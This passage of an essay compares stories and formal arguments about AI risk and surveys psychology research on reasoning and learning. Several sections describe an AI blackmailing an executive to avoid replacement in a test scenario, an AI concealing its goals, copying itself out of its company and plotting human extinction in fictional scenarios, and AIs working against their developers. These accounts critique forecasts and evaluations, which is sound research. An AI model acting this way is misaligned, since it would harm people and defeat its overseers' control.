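In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake humanity. In the story, an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of AI to help build the next. China steals the weights of one model. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human, and by September it has another, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain's staff then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it while China is close behind.

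The story has two endings. If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 the AIs kill everyone with biological weapons. If the committee slows down, researchers build a more transparent system and humanity survives, although a few people end up with enormous power.

Many details, such as the company's name or the month of the theft, could change without affecting either ending. The theft itself matters more, because without a close rival the committee would have less reason to take the risk. An objection to the theft is therefore an objection to the path to extinction, but one can answer it by supposing that China catches up in some other way.

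The copies of Agent-4 also have to work as a team. They can do this without any unusual decision theory if training gave them all the same goal for the world. If training instead taught each copy to maximise the score on its own task, they face something like the dilemma above. The story's unified conspirator therefore depends on a claim about what training produces, which would need its own evidence.

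*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who blogs as titotal, is one of the most detailed criticisms of the scenario. It examines the code behind the forecast dates, not the plot. Part of the forecast extrapolates AI's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human. In one version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

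The consequences are easy to see with numbers. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. Even infinitely many doublings add up to only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting point hardly matters:

| Time to reach a horizon of about 1,000 hours | Starting from 1 hour | Starting from 3.5 seconds |
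|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 90 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 40 months |

Making today's AI a thousand times worse delays the result by less than a year on the accelerating curve. titotal argued that little evidence supported this curve and found places where the code didn't match its written description.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, acknowledged several mistakes and corrected the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that if an AI can one day do tasks of any length that people can do, its horizon will be infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has already started or that 10% is the right figure. The group later published a new model, which at first gave later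 dates.

These errors were in the model rather than the plot, so someone who read only the story could not have found them. "March 2027" reads the same whether the forecast behind it is solid or depends on an arbitrary 10%. Formal notation revealed more in this case because the code was public, and a critic could change one number and run it again.

The criticism also affected the conclusion less than it might seem to, because the committee could still face the same choice if the same events happened in 2033, though people would have more time to prepare. The authors had treated 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. They compared the exercise to a war game about Taiwan, which can be useful even though no war would follow the script. They also hoped that a specific story would let people judge later who had been right. Both are sensible reasons for writing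 a scenario, but neither is evidence of how probable the endings are.

### Sable and the melting ice cube

Yudkowsky and Soares put a takeover story in the middle of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An invented company, Galvanic, trains an AI called Sable and lets it think about hard mathematical problems on a very large number of chips at once. Sable becomes much more capable than its makers realise and hides what it wants. It gets copies of itself out of the company and acquires money and human helpers. Eventually it releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment, and by the end of the story everyone has died.

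Yudkowsky had warned about burdensome details years earlier, and he and Soares don't claim that events will follow this path. They predict only the ending. Nobody can foresee how each molecule will move when an ice cube falls into hot water, but anyone can foresee that the ice will melt. Any one path may be extremely improbable even when the ending is almost certain.

The logic is correct, and Tversky and Kahneman's paper lends it some support. They note that people tend to overestimate the chance of an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps and underestimate the chance of one that can happen in many unlikely ways. If there are 20 independent routes to a takeover, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

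But the routes may share a premise. Suppose all 20 require AI to acquire goals that conflict with ours, and that this has a 20% chance. If it happens, each route independently has a 25% chance of succeeding. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.75²⁰) ≈ 20%. Adding more routes can't raise it above 20%. Replacing the disease with a cyberattack or a war between humans therefore gives no evidence about the premise they all need. We know from physics that almost every path for the ice cube ends in water. Yudkowsky and Soares need a similar argument about AI, which they give in the rest of the book rather than in the story.

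After Tetlock's experts imagined several ways Canada could break up, they overrated the likelihood of such possibilities in general, not just one of them. A reader therefore can't safely estimate how likely a class of scenarios is by imagining more of them.

Critics of the Sable story concentrated on the sudden jump in its abilities. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* and agrees that the danger is serious, complained in his review of the book that the jump made the story needlessly dramatic, since the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on it. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, raised a deeper objection in *More Was Possible* (2025). She argued that the book's conclusion depends on AI improving very fast, an assumption its authors don't properly defend.

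Alexander treated the jump as an inessential detail, while Collier treated it as a hidden assumption. MIRI researcher Max Harms sided with Alexander in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replying that the argument doesn't require a fast takeoff. He argued that however slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and people will have had no practice with such a system.

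One way to decide between them is to retell the story without the jump. Galvanic now builds a series of models, each slightly better than the last. Some early ones try to escape and fail, and the company studies why. If what it learns also works on the first model able to escape, the ending changes, so the jump was essential. If that model differs in a way that makes the earlier lessons useless, the ending stays the same. Harms is right that there will be a first dangerous system however fast AI progresses, but that doesn't make practice on weaker ones worthless. The disagreement is about how well safety methods carry over from one model to the next, a question that doesn't arise in the original story because Sable has no such predecessors.

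### Stories that researchers tell to AI systems

Some scenarios are written for an AI to read. To find out whether a model would *scheme*, meaning pursue its own goals while hiding them from the people in charge, researchers often place it in an invented situation and see what it does. In a well-known example, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model manages a fictional company's email. It learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials.

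*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) warns against reading too much into such results. It compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe was famous for signing "water" and "bird" near a swan, which looked like an invented word but might have been two separate remarks. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the recordings and concluded that Nim was largely responding to his teachers' prompts.

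Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on AI scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, loose use of words such as "wants" and "pretends", and no clear theory of what scheming would be. They want researchers to say in advance what would count as scheming and to compare each scenario with versions that differ in one respect. They don't argue that AI systems can't scheme.

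The blackmail scenario shows why experimental controls matter. An affair mentioned in an email just before a shutdown is the kind of detail a novelist plants for later use. The model may have been protecting itself or continuing the story as the clues suggested, and the 96% rate fits either explanation.

Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. If it had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect the opposite pattern. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

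The researchers also acknowledged that the scenario was contrived and said they had seen no such blackmail in real use at the time. They defended it as a way to find failures before those failures cause harm. This defense is reasonable if the claim is that a model *can* behave this way despite its safety training, but it doesn't justify citing 96% as the model's general tendency to blackmail people.

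Even a contrived scenario can matter when enough people use a system. Suppose the scenario requires that a model has access to somebody's secrets, faces replacement and has no obvious harmless way to object. If each condition holds independently in 1% of sessions, all three occur together in one session in a million. A billion sessions would then include 1,000 such cases, and at a rate of 96% the model would attempt blackmail in 960 of them. These figures are invented, and the real ones would have to come from records of how people use such systems.

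## Do people reason more accurately about symbols or about cases?

Careful people have made mistakes with both symbols and stories in the examples so far, but a few striking cases can't show which form leads to more mistakes. Finding out requires giving similar people the same problem in both forms and counting their mistakes. Psychologists have done this since at least the 1920s, mostly with short logic puzzles and student volunteers. They call it a *content effect* when changing a problem's subject matter, but not its logical form, changes how accurately people solve it.

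### Four cards

The best-known of these puzzles is the psychologist Peter Wason's *selection task*. Four cards on a table show D, K, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other?

- D: yes, because the number on the back might not be 3.
- K: no, because the claim is only about cards with a D.
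- 3: no, because neither a D nor any other letter on the back would break the rule.
- 7: yes, because a D on the back would break the rule.

Most people choose D and 3, or D alone. *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) lists the results of four earlier experiments, in which only 5 of 128 students chose exactly D and 7. Research cited in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that even academic mathematicians got an abstract version right less than half the time.

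Wason and Shapiro first tried to prevent the mistake by teaching the logic. They gave 24 students a similar rule, that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side, and took them through 24 cards one at a time. Some students turned each card over and said whether it made the rule true or false. Others named something that would make the rule true or false if it were on the hidden side. The experimenter corrected anyone who missed that a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule. Only 7 of the 24 then solved the selection task for the same rule, so people can evidently know what would refute a claim and still not look for it.

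In a second experiment, Wason and Shapiro gave 16 students the letters and numbers. Another 16 got a claim by the experimenter about four journeys, such as "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", with cards showing Manchester, Leeds, Car and Train. The right cards are Manchester and Train, since a train journey to Manchester would break the rule. Ten of the 16 students solved the journey version, compared with 2 of the 16 who saw letters and numbers.

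### Why did Manchester help?

Wason and Shapiro suggested three reasons. Towns and trains may be easier to think about than letters and numbers. Travelling may connect a town and a train more naturally than a card connects the letter and number on its two sides. Or the four journeys may form a coherent whole, so people pay attention to all four cards instead of just the ones the rule mentions. They proposed separating these explanations with rules such as "Every time I go to K I travel by 3", which keeps the travelling but removes the towns.

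In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox tested American subjects and could not reproduce the effect with the travel puzzle or with a puzzle about British postage, in which sealed letters needed a more expensive stamp than unsealed ones. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes these failures as part of a decade of seemingly contradictory results.

But Griggs and Cox did find a version about the legal drinking age that Americans could solve. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports a success rate of 75%. Lampinen and colleagues give a similar example, in which anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. It seems obvious to check what the 16-year-old is drinking, although this card corresponds to the 7 that most people ignore.

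One explanation is that realistic content helps only when it reminds people of the answer. Americans knew about underage drinking but not about British stamps. According to a second article in Psychology in Action, two rival theories from the 1980s held that people reason with something more general than specific memories but less general than formal logic. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn patterns for reasoning about permission, such as "to do this, you must first do that". Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that people are especially good at spotting cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

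The drinking puzzle also gives people a different task from the original. They have to find out who is breaking a rule that everyone accepts, whereas in the letter and Manchester versions they have to find out whether a claim is true. Some of the improvement may therefore come from an easier task rather than more familiar content.

The dispute matters for scenarios about advanced AI because nobody has memories of a superintelligent machine. If content helps only by prompting memories, a vivid takeover story may not make its logic any easier to check. The two later theories suggest that stories about permission are an exception. If an AI assistant may delete files only with Alice's approval, a reader would probably think to check the files she refused to let it delete, just as one thinks to check the 16-year-old. A story about an AI's expected utility has no comparable prompt.

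### Cheap cigarettes

Familiar content can also make people worse at logic. One example is the argument that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world, and cheap, non-addictive cigarettes also existed, both premises would be true, but every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

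The premises do imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is harder to believe. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used such pairs to separate logic from belief. They asked students whether each conclusion followed, and counted how many said yes:

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
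|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The students showed strong belief bias. In the first experiment, they accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed.

The arguments in that experiment appeared in short passages written like news articles, so the prose might have distracted people from the logic. In the second experiment, Evans and colleagues gave 16 students only the premises and conclusions. Seven of them accepted the invalid argument with a believable conclusion, compared with 10 of 16 students who did the same task with the passages. The difference was not statistically significant, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. In the third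 experiment, the researchers stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically, and belief bias persisted. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found it again with 157 participants, who were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

An argument's validity affects people's judgments more when its conclusion is unbelievable. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations: people check the logic only when they doubt the conclusion, or they misunderstand what "must follow" means. On the second explanation, people may accept the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes just because the premises about cheap cigarettes don't contradict it.

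If the first explanation is right and carries over to arguments about AI, readers who find it absurd that AI will kill everyone would check a flawed argument for that conclusion most carefully. But the students also rejected about half of the *valid* arguments for conclusions they didn't believe, so a sceptic's rejection would be weak evidence of a flaw. The percentages shouldn't be applied to readers of alignment papers, since they come from students judging short arguments about topics such as cigarettes and police dogs.

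### When familiar content helps

The results from the drinking puzzle and the cigarette argument are compatible, because in both cases people use what they know about the subject as well as the form of the argument. Such knowledge helps when it brings a relevant counterexample to mind, and it hurts when it only makes the conclusion seem right. Someone who thinks about bars soon thinks of a 16-year-old with a beer, which is the case that would break the rule. Someone who thinks about addiction soon thinks of heroin or alcohol, which confirms that the conclusion is true but doesn't show whether it follows from the premises.

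Two scenarios from earlier sections show the difference. When people picture the assistant with code for Alice's computer, they ask why it doesn't just tell her what it knows. Picturing a thousand copies of one AI escaping together doesn't prompt them to ask how the copies make decisions.

### Engineers reading formal specifications

Symbols might protect people from belief bias by hiding the subject matter. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Rick Vinter, Martin Loomes and Diana Kornbrot tested 120 academics, students and computing professionals who knew Z, a formal notation for specifying what a program should do. The participants had used Z for an average of 4.6 years, and 110 had studied formal logic. In each of four experiments, 20 people saw rules about coloured shapes, and another 20 saw rules of the same form with realistic names.

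One of the realistic problems concerned a nuclear reactor. According to the specification, if the coolant is above its maximum temperature, the status report is not "Ok". The report is not "Ok". You can't conclude anything about the temperature from this, because the specification doesn't rule out other causes of a bad report. In some versions of this type of problem, up to 45% of people drew a conclusion anyway.

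In the experiment on "if", people answered 79% of the abstract problems and 90% of the realistic ones correctly. In the other experiments, on "and", "or", "some" and "all", the abstract group did better on many tasks. Vinter and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that formal notation harms reasoning by removing the subject matter. They also dispute the claim that people generally find it easier to reason with formal expressions. An earlier report, *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (1997), found that many everyday mistakes about "some" and "all" carry over to arguments written in Z.

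The group with realistic names showed signs both of belief bias and that realism helped. So even in a completely formal specification, the labels can cause readers' beliefs to influence their reasoning. The online complaint about calling an action in a toy model "fetch the coffee" was based on much the same worry.

Vinter and colleagues used their results to predict how often people would make a given inference. In their example, a missile system reports either "Hit" or "Miss". The specification states that if the missile's position differs from the target's, the report is "Miss". The report is "Hit", so the positions must be the same. Because there are only two possible reports, an engineer could instead write that if the report is "Hit", the positions are the same. The two rules are logically equivalent, but their formula gives a novice very different chances of reaching the right conclusion:

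| Rule in the specification | Single-letter names | Realistic names |
|---|---|---|
| If the positions differ, the report is "Miss" | 60% | 79% |
| If the report is "Hit", the positions are the same | 93% | 97% |

Changing the names helps here, but turning the rule round helps more. Stating each premise in the direction the argument uses it might therefore help readers check an argument more than replacing its letters with concrete terms such as "robot". These predictions are rough. The formula classified 88% of the answers correctly, but about 85% were right, so guessing "right" every time would have done almost as well. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, reaches the safer conclusion that subject matter, negation and expertise all affect how people reason about formal specifications.

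### An equation that meant nothing

Formal notation can also impress people who don't understand it. Kimmo Eriksson, who moved from pure mathematics to social science, thought that people in his new field often used equations to make papers look impressive. To test whether this works, Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, recruited 200 Americans online with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research, and asked them to rate the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications.

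Each person saw one of the two abstracts with an extra sentence at the end. The sentence gave an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in the abstract. The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
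| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

Eriksson randomly chose which abstract got the equation, so the overall advantage probably comes from the equation itself. The advantage is small compared with the standard deviation between people, which was 21 points. The difference between fields is harder to interpret, because people with science degrees may differ from the others in more than mathematical training.

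Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Eriksson's result. A related claim, that trivial graphs and formulas make advertisements more persuasive, failed the one replication attempt listed in FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications. Eriksson also asked people to rate research rather than find mistakes in it. His result is therefore a reason to suspect that readers without technical training may give a formal alignment argument too much credit, but it is not strong evidence.

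Even meaningful numbers can lead people to make mistakes. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) found, in three studies with 3,193 people in total, that people are tempted to calculate when a problem contains numbers, even if the answer requires no mathematics. The more tempting the calculation, the fewer people answered correctly. A worked scenario may carry the same risk. A reader who confirms that 0.9 × 1 is less than 1 might feel they have checked the coffee robot's argument, without asking why anyone would switch the robot off at random.

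### Do language models have the same biases?

Language models now help people check arguments, so content effects in the models matter too. Lampinen and colleagues gave similar problems to people and to several models of the time, including GPT-3.5. Subject matter made no significant difference to accuracy on very easy inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Both people and models judged arguments like the one about cigarettes more accurately when logic and belief agreed. Realistic rules also helped people and most of the models on the selection task, although people did no better than chance overall.

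Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 later models on 160 arguments. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. For the four most accurate models, the difference was less than 2 points. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 99.6% of all questions correctly.

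The average is less informative than it looks because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions about made-up things such as "blargs" as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 where they "conflicted". A program that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points, even though belief played no part in its answers. The most biased model in the study, Llama 3.2 3B, showed a difference of 47 points, and it called most of the *valid* arguments invalid. The results for the best models are more reliable, because a model that gets nearly everything right can show little bias of any kind.

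The SemEval-2026 Task 11 competition asked teams to build systems that judge arguments by logic alone. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, simulated how large a content effect an unbiased system would show by chance on the 191 test arguments. Only four entries in the main English task showed a significantly larger effect. The test was small, so it could have missed weaker biases.

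Kartáč and colleagues also used the same small language model in three ways. It judged arguments in English, translated them into logical formulas and judged those, or only translated them and left the judging to a *theorem prover*, a program that applies fixed rules of logic.

| Method | Accuracy | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the English | 84% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas | 79% | 20.2 |
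| Model translates, then theorem prover judges | 96% | 2.3 |

Translation alone didn't make the model more logical. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so what the model knew about computers could influence it. The theorem prover doesn't use the words' meanings. Symbols seem to remove belief bias only when the person or program handling them ignores their meaning, which may be difficult for someone reading about an agent and its shutdown button. Another entry, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), likewise converted each argument to its logical structure before a fixed procedure judged it, which substantially reduced content effects. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that training small models on a mixture of ordinary and symbolic language also lowered the bias.

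When Kartáč and colleagues looked at 21 apparent errors on their practice set, they found that the official answer was wrong in ten cases. For example, the answer key called this argument invalid: every animal is flightless, and every bird is an animal, so every bird is flightless. The argument is valid but has an absurd conclusion, and Evans's students wrongly rejected arguments of this kind about half the time.

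Asking a model to show its reasoning doesn't reliably help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models told to reason step by step often produced steps that looked logical but led to whichever answer their beliefs favoured. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models give up a conclusion when new evidence counts against it. It found a significant bias towards the original belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, though extended thinking suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B. Several models correctly labelled the new evidence as weakening the conclusion, then said in the same turn that the conclusion still followed. Anyone using such a model to check an argument could therefore get a reply that contains a correct objection but gives the wrong verdict.

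## What do worked examples teach, and does it transfer?

Yudkowsky thought people would have to do exercises to see what failed safety proposals had in common, but he didn't know which exercises to set. Educational psychologists have long studied the related questions of whether people learn a general idea better from cases or from symbols, and whether they can then apply it somewhere new, which psychologists call *transfer*. Their experiments measure how well people, mostly students, learn correct procedures, not how well they criticise disputed arguments. The results can therefore suggest how a reader might come to understand an argument about AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the reader would notice a flaw in it.

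### Studying solutions instead of finding them

Suppose a student has to solve (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d* for *a*. A *worked example* shows each step:

1. Multiply both sides by *c*: *a* + *b* = *cd*
2. Subtract *b* from both sides: *a* = *cd* − *b*

Without the example, she has to find these steps herself. She might start by subtracting *b* from both sides, which is allowed but gets her no closer to the solution.

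In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested whether beginners learn more algebra by searching for solutions or by reading them. Some students studied a worked example and then solved a similar equation, while others solved every equation themselves. The students who studied examples spent less time learning, and later solved similar equations faster and with fewer mistakes. Psychologists now call this result the *worked example effect*, and Reed, Corbett and colleagues (2013) describe the study as seminal.

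But the benefit appeared only on equations with the same structure as the examples, so these students had learned to solve a type of equation without getting better at algebra in general.

The usual explanation concerns working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A beginner searching for a solution has to compare the equation with the goal, pick a difference between them, look for a rule that reduces it and remember what she has already tried. According to Likourezos and Kalyuga, this puts a heavy load on working memory. That leaves little capacity for noticing a pattern that would help next time. Sweller and Cooper found that experienced students know such patterns. University mathematics students were better than younger pupils at remembering equations and at telling apart similar-looking ones that need different methods. But times and error counts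 don't measure memory load directly, so the claim about load is an inference.

Likourezos and Kalyuga also describe an *expertise-reversal effect*, in which people who already know the method learn more by solving problems than by reading solutions. A step-by-step scenario that helps a newcomer follow an argument about AI may therefore do little for a specialist.

### Explaining each step

People also differ in what they do with an example. In *Self-explanations* (1989), Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded eight students thinking aloud as they studied worked examples in mechanics from a college textbook. The students who later solved problems well had explained the steps to themselves more often, and their explanations added conditions the textbook left out. For instance, if a textbook set two forces equal without comment, a student might add that they are equal because the block is at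 rest.

Such a condition is a hidden assumption, so self-explanation resembles part of what a critic does. A reader who tried it on the coffee robot would pause at the claim that the robot is certain to deliver the coffee once it has cut the wire. The claim holds only if nobody can stop the robot another way, such as by standing in front of it.

The study of eight students can't show that explaining *causes* learning, because better students may explain more. Chi and colleagues later asked one group of schoolchildren to explain each sentence of a passage about blood circulation, while another group read the passage twice. The group that explained learned more, which is better evidence of causation. But both studies used correct material. A reader who explains each step of a faulty argument might supply a justification the author never had, much as readers of the do() formula mentally corrected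 its wrong letter.

### Cups, shapes and ladybirds

The best-known experiment on transfer used a number system with three elements, which we can call 0, 1 and 2. Combining two of them means adding them and subtracting 3 if the total is 3 or more, so 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Mathematicians call this system a cyclic group of order 3.

Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler taught the system to undergraduates in 2008 without mentioning groups. Some students learned it with pictures of measuring cups that were one-third full, two-thirds full or completely full, and worked out how much liquid was left over after combining cups. For example, two-thirds and two-thirds fill one container and leave one-third. Other students learned rules for combining meaningless shapes, such as "two circles make a diamond".

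Everyone then took a test about a children's game with a ladybird, a vase and a book. The researchers told them that the game followed the rules they had just learned and gave a few examples, but didn't explain which object matched which cup or shape. Both groups had learned their own version about equally well, but in the game, the students who learned with shapes averaged 76% and those who learned with cups averaged 44%.

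Ohio State University's *Concrete Examples Don't Help Students Learn Math, Study Finds* (2008) describes several attempts to help the second group. Students who got two or three concrete examples still did no better than chance, even when the researchers explained how two of the examples were alike. When students had to compare two examples and write down the similarities themselves, about 44% did well and the rest were still guessing. Students who learned with cups and then shapes did worse than those who learned only with shapes.

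The students in Kaminski's experiment didn't use variables, although Kaminski concluded that teachers should strip concepts down to "variables and numbers". A circle in the experiment is one particular object with no meaning, whereas *p* in the coffee robot's equation stands for any probability. The students with shapes also had a story about an archaeologist trying to understand the symbols of an ancient civilisation. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of example, neither of which was a toy formalism.

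### What had transferred?

The education researcher M. G. Jones objected in 2009 that the game was much more similar to the shapes than to the cups. Cups hold amounts you can add, while shapes and toys do not. Kaminski, Sloutsky and Heckler (2009) defended their result in *Concrete Instantiations of Mathematics*, reporting that people who were given descriptions of the different versions, but not taught the rules, didn't rate the game as significantly more similar to the shapes than to the cups.

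That reply misses a difference that appears only in the rules. *Different Presentations of a Mathematical Concept Can Support Learning in Complementary Ways* (Lampinen and McClelland, 2018) points out that one-third of a cup is a natural unit, because two of them make two-thirds. Among the shapes, two circles make a diamond and two diamonds make a circle, so neither is the natural unit. Someone who has learned with cups may look for the toy that corresponds to one-third. Two of the three toys would work equally well mathematically, but she doesn't know that and finds nothing to help her choose.

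Two later experiments tested the objection. In *Abstract or Concrete Examples in Learning Mathematics?*, De Bock, Deprez and colleagues (2011) added a second transfer test that used slices of pizza, which also represent amounts. Each student took only one of the two tests.

Trninic, Kapur and Sinha (2019), in *The Disappearing "Advantages of Abstract Examples in Learning Math"*, suspected that the cups were just a bad example. In the original, combining one-third and two-thirds leaves a full cup, where one would expect nothing left over, and combining two full cups makes one full cup. The researchers replaced the full cup with an empty one. They also presented every version as a children's game and used tennis balls for the second test. The table gives the average scores they report for all three experiments.

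| Experiment | Learned with | Toys test | Pizza or tennis-ball test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminski and colleagues | Shapes | 76% | – |
| | Cups | 44% | – |
| De Bock and colleagues | Shapes | 75% | 73% |
| | Cups | 50% | 84% |
| Trninic and colleagues | Shapes | 78% | 90% |
| | Cups | 73% | 95% |

De Bock and colleagues reproduced the original result and then reversed it by changing the test. Students who had learned with cups could use what they knew as long as the new problem was also about amounts. Those who had learned with shapes did about equally well on either test. They averaged 74% over the two tests, against 67% for students who had learned with cups, so shapes still look like the safer choice in this experiment if a teacher doesn't know where students will need an idea.

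But a good score doesn't show that a student understands the system. De Bock and colleagues also asked students to justify an answer. According to Lampinen and McClelland, those who had learned with shapes mentioned more ideas from group theory but seemed to understand very little of it. Those who had learned with cups mentioned some of these ideas too, along with the arithmetic of remainders. A report for the Nuffield Foundation attributes the wider dispute over abstract teaching to the lack of agreed, trustworthy measures of understanding.

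With an empty cup, the advantage of shapes on the toys test shrank to 5 points, which could easily be due to chance with 38 students in each group. Trninic and colleagues think the empty cup made the biggest difference, but they changed several things at once and can't be sure. They also kept every student in their analysis, while the two earlier studies had excluded anyone who scored below chance in the learning phase. In their data, only students who learned with shapes scored that low, so excluding them would favour the shapes, although here it would not have changed the results.

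Trninic and colleagues' last test used a five-element number system in which 4 + 2 = 1. Students who had started with cups scored 78% and those who had started with shapes scored 70%. The difference was again not significant when all students were included. By then, all of them had also worked through the toys and the tennis balls, so this test is weak evidence about which kind of example is better to start with.

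The full cup made the story more familiar, because a third and two-thirds do make a whole, but it encouraged the wrong idea about the system. A scenario about AI can mislead in the same way. Someone who learns about shutdown from the coffee robot may conclude that the danger comes from machines that move around, even though the equations apply equally to a program that only sends emails.

### From a case to symbols

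One compromise is to start with a concrete case and remove its details step by step. *Concreteness fading in mathematics and science instruction* (Fyfe, McNeil and colleagues, 2014) recommends this method, which the psychologist Jerome Bruner proposed in the 1960s. A teacher introducing the number three might show three apples, then a picture of three apples, three red dots, three tally marks and finally the numeral 3. For the coffee robot, one would start in the office kitchen, then replace the 10% chance of shutdown with *p*, and end with the equations.

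McNeil and Fyfe (2012), in *“Concreteness fading” promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*, tested concreteness fading by teaching Kaminski's number system to 73 undergraduates. One group learned only with shapes, and a second learned with cups, pizza slices and tennis balls. The fading group started with cups, then moved to the Roman numerals I, II and III, and then to shapes. Everyone answered the same number of practice questions and took a 24-question transfer test immediately, after one week and after three weeks.

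The fading group averaged 22.9 correct answers over the three tests. The group with only shapes scored about 21 each time. The group with only concrete examples rose from 16.7 on the first test to 19.8 on the third, when it was no longer significantly behind the shapes group. Kaminski and colleagues had found no benefit from following cups with shapes, but they had never shown students which shape replaced which cup.

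The advantage of fading is smaller than it first appears. McNeil and Fyfe compared the fading group with the other two groups combined, and the concrete group lowered the combined average. The fading group's advantage over the shapes-only group was less than two questions out of 24. The tests also used arbitrary objects like those in the original game, so Jones's objection applies too. And the concrete group may have caught up partly because the first test gave it practice with such objects.

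Other tests have had mixed results. Learning and the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning* describes a successful one, in which children learned what an equals sign means from a real balance, then pictures of a balance, then written sums. In earlier experiments on electrical circuits, reported in *Teaching with concrete and abstract visual representations* (2011), students who moved from concrete diagrams to abstract ones did worse on transfer than students who used abstract diagrams throughout. Showing both kinds together worked well. *One Instructional Sequence Fits all?* (2021) questions whether fading suits physics, chemistry and biology as well as it suits mathematics.

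Lampinen and McClelland think an example helps by connecting a new idea to something the learner already knows, and that concrete versus abstract is a false choice. They taught adults a number system with six elements, in which 4 + 4 = 2. Some learned to add and then subtract 6 if necessary, while others learned to move an arrow clockwise around a hexagon. Both groups learned the basic operation equally well, but each did better than the other on some of the ideas that built on it. Teaching both methods and asking people to work out how the two corresponded helped at least some learners without taking more time.

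Researchers don't agree on what "concrete" means. *Towards a taxonomy of concreteness and abstraction in mathematics education* (2025) examined 318 articles and found that the word could mean familiar, tangible or specific. A measuring cup is all three, but a story about a superintelligent machine escaping from its data centre is specific and unfamiliar. If cups help because people already know how liquids behave, the story may not help in the same way, however detailed it is.

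### Explaining someone else's mistake

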